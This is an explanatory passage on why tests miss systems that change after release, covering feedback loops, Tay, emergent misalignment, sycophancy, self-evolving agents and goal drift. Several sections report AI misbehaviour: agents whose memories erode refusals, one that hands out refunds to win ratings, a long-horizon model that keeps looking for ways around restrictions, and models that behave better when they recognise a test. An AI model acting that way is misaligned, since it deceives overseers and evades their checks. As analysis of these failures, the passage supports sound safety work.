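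The theorem gives the final result, but not how long the system takes to reach it. In this simple urn, B's balls grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's. Starting with 100 of each, the typical path reaches a 90% share for B after about 3.5 trillion recorded crimes, far more than any police force would record. Larger differences in crime rates shorten the process, and so does discarding old records, because new ones then make up more of the total.

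Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 records, and each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Based on estimated drug use, the area with 609 records should have received 56.7% of the patrols. But over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%.

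Real police records also include crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the patrols go. When the researchers gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the urn still settled at the wrong share, but much closer to the correct one. With the Oakland rates, it settled at about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. However, the model assumes that residents report crime at the true rate wherever the police are, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes the result look better than it should.

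The researchers also propose a correction. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, and if it gets 10%, the software should ignore 10%. Both areas then contribute the same proportion of their crime rates, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The researchers tested this in simulations lasting a year, using the model behind PredPol, a commercial system. Without the correction, the model's predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right rates. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. These were simulations of two areas at a time, so they do not measure what happened in any city that used the software.

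Tests before release miss this process because they use records that the software has not yet affected. Tests on later records are not much better, because once the patrols go only to area B, the software predicts that they will find crime there, and the later records match that prediction.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This influence can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) mentions a video service that displays a clip prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers who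 hear that a road is clear may fill it.

In performative prediction, *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. Releasing a different model changes this distribution, whereas in an ordinary test, developers treat the distribution as fixed and look for the model with the smallest error on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise the model and the data shift when they deploy it.

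Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Some invented numbers show how retraining behaves. Suppose 6% of a group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the real default rate:

default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted rate

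The bank's first model, trained on old data, predicts that 6% of borrowers will default. The bank raises its interest rate accordingly, and 8.4% default. After retraining, the model predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. With further rounds, the default rate rises to 9.7%, then 9.9%, approaching 10%. A model that predicts 10% is exactly right, so retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

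Each retraining in this example multiplies the distance from 10% by 0.4. Their main theorem gives a similar result for a broad class of models. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly training responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The distance to the stable model shrinks by at least this factor in each round. If the bank's 0.4 were 1.1, its predictions would grow with every retraining until they reached 100%. Traffic forecasts can swing instead. If a forecast of a clear road jams it, and a forecast of a jam empties it, a model that learns only from yesterday's traffic may be wrong every day.

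A stable forecast may exist even when retraining does not find it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount an argument that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, made in the 1950s. If the outcome is plotted against the published forecast, both from 0% to 100%, and the curve has no jumps, it must cross the diagonal where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true. Newer theory also makes use of loops that do not settle. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo from the same year. If a learner's average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, picking at random among its past versions gives an approximately stable predictor, however the data respond.

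A stable model passes tests more easily, but that does not make it a good model. The bank's final model predicts that 10% of the group will default, and 10% do, so a test on the bank's current data would show no error, even though only 6% would have defaulted at the ordinary interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict their predictions. To discover the lower default rate, the bank would have to offer some of these customers the ordinary rate and see how many defaulted.

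### Pilots and controllers that adapt to each other

A pilot and an adaptive controller both learn, so they can form a feedback loop. He, Lee and Davies (2012) warn in *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* that the two may "co-adapt in adverse ways". They think traditional testing is unlikely to provide guarantees in this case, and propose statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty.

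Suppose a damaged aircraft responds half as strongly as it should. The pilot notices and pushes the stick twice as far, and at the same time the controller doubles its gain. Either change alone would have solved the problem, but together they make the response twice as strong as it should be. Both then undo their corrections, and the response falls back to half the correct strength. If neither adjusts for the other, this cycle can continue indefinitely.

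The controller would pass a test with a simulated pilot who never adapts, because the controller would correct the response in one step. Training the pilot on a fixed controller would also go well. The fault appears only when both are learning, so the engineers would need to test the controller with pilots who have time to change their habits.

### Hostile users and Microsoft's Tay

The pilot at least wants the aircraft to fly properly. Some people who supply a system's data want it to fail.

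In March 2016 Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from conversations with users. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company had designed it to imitate a good-natured young American. Within hours it was repeating users' offensive messages, and it later produced racially and politically charged messages of its own. Microsoft shut it down a day after release. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the messages did not reflect how Microsoft had designed Tay.

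Learning does not explain everything that went wrong. A chatbot with fixed parameters can repeat an offensive message if its program allows it to copy users. The later messages, which Tay composed itself, are better evidence that the conversations had changed it. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019), in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, use Tay to illustrate how hard it is to validate a model that learns continuously. (This is P. Santhanam of IBM, not the Boeing engineer who defended adaptive software as deterministic.)

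Hostile users undermine the statistical argument for testing even a fixed chatbot, because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose one ordinary conversation in a million triggers a fault. A sample of 3,000 conversations would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the developers might reasonably consider it rare. But a user who discovers the trigger can use it in every conversation. This mostly affects that user's own conversations if the chatbot is fixed, but a chatbot that learns from them may give the altered answers to everyone else as well.

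Hostile users can also supply far more than their share of the data. If 1% of users are hostile and each sends 50 times as many messages as any other user, they supply about a third of all messages. A system that learns equally from every message will give them about a third of the influence. Data from the field usually arrive without correct answers, and Santhanam and colleagues describe asking users to mark the correct answers as one solution. This also gives hostile users a direct way to teach the system wrong answers.

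Microsoft had an interest in blaming the users, but its account is plausible, and it does not rule out a mistake in the design. Anyone could write to Tay, so its real conditions of use included coordinated abuse. A test with cooperative users, however large, could not have shown how Tay's learning would respond to such abuse.

### Side effects of narrow training

Developers can also cause unexpected changes by fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security weaknesses. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in one version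 of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. When the examples presented insecure code as educational, models fine-tuned on them did not develop the problem either, so the effect depended on the context in which the assistant provided the insecure code. This is probably because an assistant that hands over dangerous code without saying so is behaving badly in a way that extends to other subjects.

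Later work found similar effects after fine-tuning on subjects other than programming. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its training subject and collected eight answers to each.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
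| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

These shares apply to the prompts the researchers chose, and ordinary users might see a higher or lower rate. The researchers also compared how likely each model was to give a fixed harmful answer rather than a harmless one. For all three models, fine-tuning made the harmful answer relatively more likely in nine of the ten pairs they had set aside for validation. This is weaker evidence, because there were only ten pairs and the medical model had written the answers.

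*Re-Emergent Misalignment* presents the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would make it a kind of forgetting. The educational control counts against the simplest version of that idea, because if training on insecure code merely overwrote the earlier training, the educational examples should have overwritten it too. But the controls do not settle the question, because the two sets of examples may have moved the models' answers by different amounts, which on Shenfeld and colleagues' account would affect how much the models forgot.

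Developers who fine-tune a model on code will test the code it writes. Those tests don't show how it answers medical or personal questions, and the developers may see no reason to repeat the general tests that the original model passed. Yet a few general questions can be enough to reveal a problem. If 27% of the model's answers to such questions are harmful, asking ten gives about a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

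### How quickly the changes happen, and whether they can be undone

The processes differ in speed. They also differ in what remains after the developers restore an older version.

| Process | Speed | What remains after restoring an old version |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from noise | Gradual, during calm operation | The calm conditions that caused it |
| Forgetting | Within one round of training | The need for the new skill |
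| Feedback loop | Usually gradual, over many rounds | Records and habits that the system has influenced |
| Hostile users | Within hours in Tay's case | The users, and the messages already sent |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Within one round of training | The harmful training examples |

A gradual change can still have a sudden effect. The controller's gain may shrink over hours of smooth flight without anyone noticing, until the first strong gust exposes the whole loss. Forgetting and the side effects of fine-tuning may build up gradually during training, but users see all of the change at once when the developers release the new version.

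Restoring an old version works best when the problem comes from forgetting or narrow fine-tuning, because the harm is in the parameters. A saved copy of the earlier model brings back the earlier answers, but it also removes whatever the new training added. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025) recommends keeping the data and settings used for each version as well as the model. Without them, developers can restore the old model but may not be able to find out which examples caused the problem.

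Restoring the old model reverses only part of what a feedback loop has changed. If a police force reinstalls last year's software but keeps this year's records, the software will next be retrained on the same distorted data. The bank can return to its first model, which predicts 6%, but this will not undo the defaults that high interest rates have already caused. If the bank keeps setting interest rates by predicted risk, retraining will also move the model's prediction back towards 10%. A pilot who has learned to push the stick twice as far will keep doing so for a while after the controller returns to its original gain.

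Other software can have the same problem as the pilot. Shivashankar and colleagues write that machine-learning systems are so entangled that "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and that improving one component can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose a chatbot starts refusing too many requests, and the developers adjust a second model to rewrite its refusals. If they later restore the original chatbot, the second model will also rewrite refusals that were right. The original chatbot passed its tests, but nobody has tested it with the second model.

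## Language models and agents that change after release

An assistant such as ChatGPT can change its behaviour even if nobody has retrained its language model, because the other parts of the assistant can change separately.

A language model takes a text as input and calculates a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Other software picks one of the more likely tokens at random, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The text the model takes into account is its *context*, which includes the user's question, standing instructions from the company (the *system prompt*), earlier messages, notes from previous conversations, and anything the assistant has looked up. All of this can change while the model's parameters, or weights, stay the same.

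Suppose a new user asks an assistant which painkiller to take for a headache, and it suggests ibuprofen. Another user asks the same question, but the assistant has saved a note that this person has a stomach ulcer, so it should suggest something else. The model's weights are the same in both conversations, but the second context also contains the note.

| Layer | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
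|---|---|---|
| Model version | Further training | The supplier |
| Serving software | New code for choosing tokens | The supplier |
| Instructions | An edited system prompt | The supplier, or a company building on the model |
| Stored memory | A note about an ulcer | The assistant, from its conversations |
| Tools | A search engine that returns different results | The tool's owner, or the assistant itself |
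| Context | A long conversation | The user and the assistant |

In the formula *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), *w* stands for everything the system has learned, so it must include the saved notes. A system can therefore learn in use even if its model is frozen. Developers who test an assistant with an empty memory test only what a new user will experience.

Because the software picks tokens at random, two different answers to the same question do not prove that any layer has changed. To detect a change, testers have to ask many questions, or ask the same one many times, and compare the overall results.

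### Updates from the supplier

In 2023, companies that built products on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had little information about when or how OpenAI updated the models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of both models the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023).

| Task | Model | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified correctly | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
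| Prime numbers identified correctly | GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | GPT-4 | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |

Many people took the first row as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version did the calculation. The March version would list the possible divisors and then assert that none worked.

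Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June figure is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. The March figure is well above that, so Narayanan and Kapoor probably went too far in calling all the versions equally bad. Their test left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognise, and this may explain the difference.

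They also argued more generally that a model's abilities and its behaviour can change separately. A model gets most of its abilities from its long and expensive initial training. Fine-tuning is cheaper, so suppliers do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress an ability. The programming result fits this explanation. The June version of GPT-4 had started putting quotation marks around its code to show where it began and ended, which stopped the code from running. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code would have been correct without them.

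On these figures, a product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed 48% of the time in March and 90% in June, even if the code itself was just as good in June. The developers could fix the product with a small change, but they would first have to notice the problem.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on a set of visual puzzles. The score rose by about two points, to 27.4%, and more than 90% of the answers stayed exactly the same. Yet the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

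### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The model flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern known as *sycophancy*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests OpenAI had run on the update. The results on sets of prepared questions, on subjects such as mathematics and programming, generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none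 of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used these ratings, so it favoured sycophancy too. A larger A/B test would mostly have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version.

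Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the new version behaved differently after release than it had in the tests. The testers had no measure of flattery, so they could not count it as a failure. For everyone outside OpenAI, however, the duplication assumption had failed. A school that had checked GPT-4o's advice in March would have been using a different model by the end of April. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

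Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, one person could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

An assistant can also get worse because of faults in the computer systems that run it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three such faults from August and September 2025 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

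The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. The system also tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message affected. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

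The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third began with rounding. The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. In Anthropic's 16-bit format, 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same number, but in 32 bits they stay different. Different parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token completely. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, without knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which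 sometimes returned completely wrong results. The correction made this older fault harmful, as had happened in the Patriot.

This last fault depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. These details are part of the input case, like the timing that froze the Remote Agent, but a customer testing Claude from outside could not see or reproduce them.

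Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the test scores were too noisy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score falls by only 0.64 points. If 16% of requests fail this way, the score falls by 12.8 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions take the same route through the servers as users' questions.

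### Agents that change themselves

An *agent* is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code, reads the result and chooses the next action. Some agents also keep what they learn from one task for use in the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects their safety. It covers four parts that an agent can change: its model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, which is the series of steps it follows to produce an answer.

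Some of the models trained themselves by inventing programming tasks and solving them. All of these models gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the tasks were not harmful. The researchers tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline.

An experiment on memory used an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model for programming. The agent worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the summaries in its context. The share for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

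Memories of customer service had a different effect. The researchers simulated an agent that dealt with 100 customers in turn and saved their ratings. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten separate queries. It behaved well until round 50, so a developer who stopped testing then would have found nothing wrong, but by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Between those rounds, it had given a refund to a customer who made an unreasonable request, and the customer had rated it highly. The agent then started to use refunds to get good ratings.

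Tools that agents wrote created a problem that appeared only when the agents reused them. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack compressed folders and use it on a harmless one. A user might later give the agent a compressed folder designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The tool worked correctly the first time, but it doesn't check for this. Across 25 such pairs of tasks and eight models, the agents did something unsafe in the second task 65.5% of the time.

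In the workflow experiment, an automatic process spent 20 rounds looking for a series of steps that would improve an agent's programming. The best one was simple. The model wrote three answers, and another step chose between them. This looks harmless, but the agent now refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, compared with 36.3% before. Shao and colleagues found that the final step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, and the final step chooses any answer that is not a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

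0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts at the same request are probably not independent. Developers who tested only the model would have measured a refusal rate more than six times that of the finished agent.

Some simple corrections helped. When the researchers told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

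### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

Context length alone might explain the memory results. An agent with memories has a longer context, and models can become less reliable as the context grows, whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents with frozen weights collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks to do on the web. For comparison, they removed the memories and added the same amount of text to the instructions.

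| Model | Harmful tasks completed before | With memories | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must explain most of the increase. The comparison is imperfect because longer instructions can also remind a model how to behave. In a second set of tests, on household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30.1% of the harmful tasks at first, 26.8% with the longer instructions and 36.8% with memories, so the same conclusion holds.

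Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that memories of successful, harmless tasks give an agent many examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. For example, instructions for lighting something are useful in a kitchen but dangerous if someone wants to start a fire. The effect grew when the agent retrieved more memories for each task.

They also read through cases in which the memories had changed an agent's response from safe to unsafe. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred because the agent had previously formatted its commands wrongly and learned the right format from the memories. Its earlier responses in these cases had counted as safe only because the attempts failed. A test that counts failed attempts as safe will overestimate the safety of any agent that is still learning to use its tools.

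The agents' safety continued to fall as they gained experience in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

Agents can also lose abilities. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes losses caused by changes to all four parts, including memory, where new notes can replace old ones or compete with them. This resembles catastrophic forgetting but can happen without any change to the weights. According to the paper, earlier research on such agents measured only their performance on new tasks, so it could not have detected the loss.

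A complete record of an agent's changes may not be enough to explain its behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the rule for choosing which changes to keep may also have changed. Suppose an agent at first saves only strategies that were both fast and careful, and later starts to save any that were fast. Its log would show every strategy it saved, and each might look reasonable, but the log would not show why the careful ones had stopped appearing. The survey also notes that a safeguard that blocks a harmful action usually leaves the memory that prompted it in place, so the agent may try again in its next task.

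### Drift during a single long task

Even an agent that saves nothing between tasks builds up a long context while it works. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep following their original goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt gave it a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The agent then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue profit instead but did not directly order it to change its goal.

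In a harder version, the agent had instructions in its system prompt to pursue profit first and return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four models at this, drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, returned to buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It was slightly less reliable at selling the shares it no longer needed, and all four models were worse at selling than at buying.

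Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. In another experiment, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agent did afterwards. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies, but called this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The evidence is also indirect, because an agent that copies random text cannot trade at all, whereas a drifting agent trades for the wrong goal.

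Newer models did better on the original test but could still inherit drift from another model. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every newer model they tried followed its goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. They then had each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually identified the right goal but had difficulty carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

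A short test did not predict well which models would drift after a takeover. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message, and counted how often each model followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did better than every model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted after a takeover, and some models that did very badly in the test resisted drift better. The evidence is limited because the takeovers used a single transcript from GPT-4o mini, with ten runs per model. The effect also varied considerably when the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

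Takeovers like this can easily happen in practice, when one agent hands its work to another or a supplier updates a model while an agent is partway through a long task. Tests that start each model with an empty context cover neither case. Clearing the context removes the drift, but the agent then loses its record of the work so far.

### Problems that appear only in longer work

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff who used the model internally saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not detected. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but together led to a result nobody would have approved.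 It was also worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks.

Persistence can have a large effect even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attempt to get past a restriction works 1% of the time. A model that gives up after three attempts gets past it in 3% of cases, while one that makes 200 attempts does so in 87%. A test that ends after a few attempts would make both models look almost equally safe. OpenAI does not attribute the problems to a change in the model after its tests. The work was longer than the tests, so in terms of the duplication assumption, the conditions of use were different.

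OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained it further and added monitoring. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. But the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly. The replay is therefore much weaker evidence than the one that reproduced the Ariane failure. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks before it published the report.

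### Models that recognise a test

A model can also break the duplication assumption without changing, if it can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and a model could use any difference to recognise a test. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in that figure, and comparing the current model with a saved copy will show no difference, because the model has not evolved. In the notation used earlier, *F* and *s* are the same in the test and in the field, but the inputs differ, and the model responds to a difference that the testers did not think was important.

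## Freezing the system and testing every new version

The usual remedy for unwanted learning is to stop the system from learning while people use it. Developers release a frozen model, collect data from its use, train a new version on their own computers, and test that version before releasing it. With this approach, the flight controller whose gain crept from 2 to 2.6 would keep a gain of 2 in the air. If the recorded flights suggested that 2.6 was better, engineers would test 2.6 on the ground before any aircraft flew with it.

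Working offline also gives developers time to look at the data. Microsoft could have read Tay's conversations and removed the abusive ones before training on them.

### What freezing restores

The duplication assumption has three parts: the system in use is the same as the one tested, it starts from the same state, and it is used under the same conditions. Freezing the system restores the first part and most of the second, but not the third. The bank's model was already frozen when its error rate rose from 2% to 6% because customers had started to write about mortgages.

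Freezing a system's learned parameters does not freeze the rest of its state. The Patriot missile system's clock kept counting even though nobody was training the system, and an assistant with a frozen language model can still save notes about its users. Developers also have to freeze or reset everything else the system stores, or test the system with realistic stored values.

The FAA's 2016 research report treats a system that learns only during development much like "any other fixed design", but with some extra conditions. In its example, engineers trained a neural network on data from a detailed computer model to estimate how much fuel is in a tank from sensor readings, then froze it. The network agreed well with both the training and verification data, but its output could still have jumped between the tested points, so the engineers proved mathematically that it stayed within limits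 there. The researchers also wanted developers to show that they had disabled the system's ability to update, so that it "cannot inadvertently become adaptive in operations".

Freezing does not break a feedback loop either. If the bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk retrains its model offline once a year, the predicted default rate still climbs from 6% towards 10%, but over years instead of weeks.

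### What it costs to test each version

By the 3/*n* bound, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of at most 0.1% failures per use, but only for the version tested. To make the same claim about every version, a developer needs 3,000 new tests without a failure on each one. The last column assumes that a person takes two minutes to judge each answer.

| Releases | Tests per year | Hours of judging per year |
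|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3,000 | 100 |
| Monthly | 36,000 | 1,200 |
| Weekly | 156,000 | 5,200 |
| Daily | 1,095,000 | 36,500 |

Daily releases would keep about 20 people busy full-time. Every figure is ten times as large for a claim of one failure in 10,000 uses.

Even 1.1 million tests a year may be too few, because each new version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. A version that fails in 0.1% of uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If all 365 versions were that bad, about 18 would pass. To have less than a 5% chance of passing any of them, the developer would need about 8,900 tests per version, or 3.2 million a year.

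Testing also takes time, and the new version's training data get older during it. Suppose the bank's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every week since it collected the training data, and testing takes two weeks. With a release every four weeks, the training data of the model in use are between two and six weeks old, which adds an average of 0.4 points to the error rate. Weekly releases reduce this to 0.25 points and daily releases to about 0.2. Moving from weekly to daily releases therefore requires seven times as many tests for an improvement of about 0.05 points.

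### Self-driving cars and the miles already driven

Testing can take years when failures are rare and tests happen in real time, as with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. If 100 cars drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, they would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

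| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

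The first row is a theoretical minimum, because real cars crash. Google's cars had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles by 2015. The last row allows for failures and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Showing that the cars' death rate was 5% lower than human drivers', instead of 20% lower, would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies. They assumed that a car's failure rate stays the same. They mentioned that verifying changes in performance would take many millions of miles, but regular updates make the problem worse than their table suggests. Their fleet of 100 cars covers about 420,000 miles a week, so if the developer updates the software weekly, each version is driven only that far. A week without a crash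 would put an upper limit on that version's crash rate of about 710 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the reported rate for human drivers.

Test miles driven before an update may still be useful evidence after it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, acknowledge that redesigning a car after a fatal failure could make the fatality data obsolete. But they give a possible reason for treating the accident rate as constant. Many cars have a separate safety subsystem that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and doesn't need machine learning. If this subsystem prevents most accidents and doesn't change, the overall accident rate might stay about the same while the learned part changes.

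They call this a first approximation, because an update can change which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. Imagine that the old software makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the subsystem catches 99 of them. The new software makes only 50, but they are of a less familiar kind. The subsystem catches 45 of them, so there are now five accidents instead of one.

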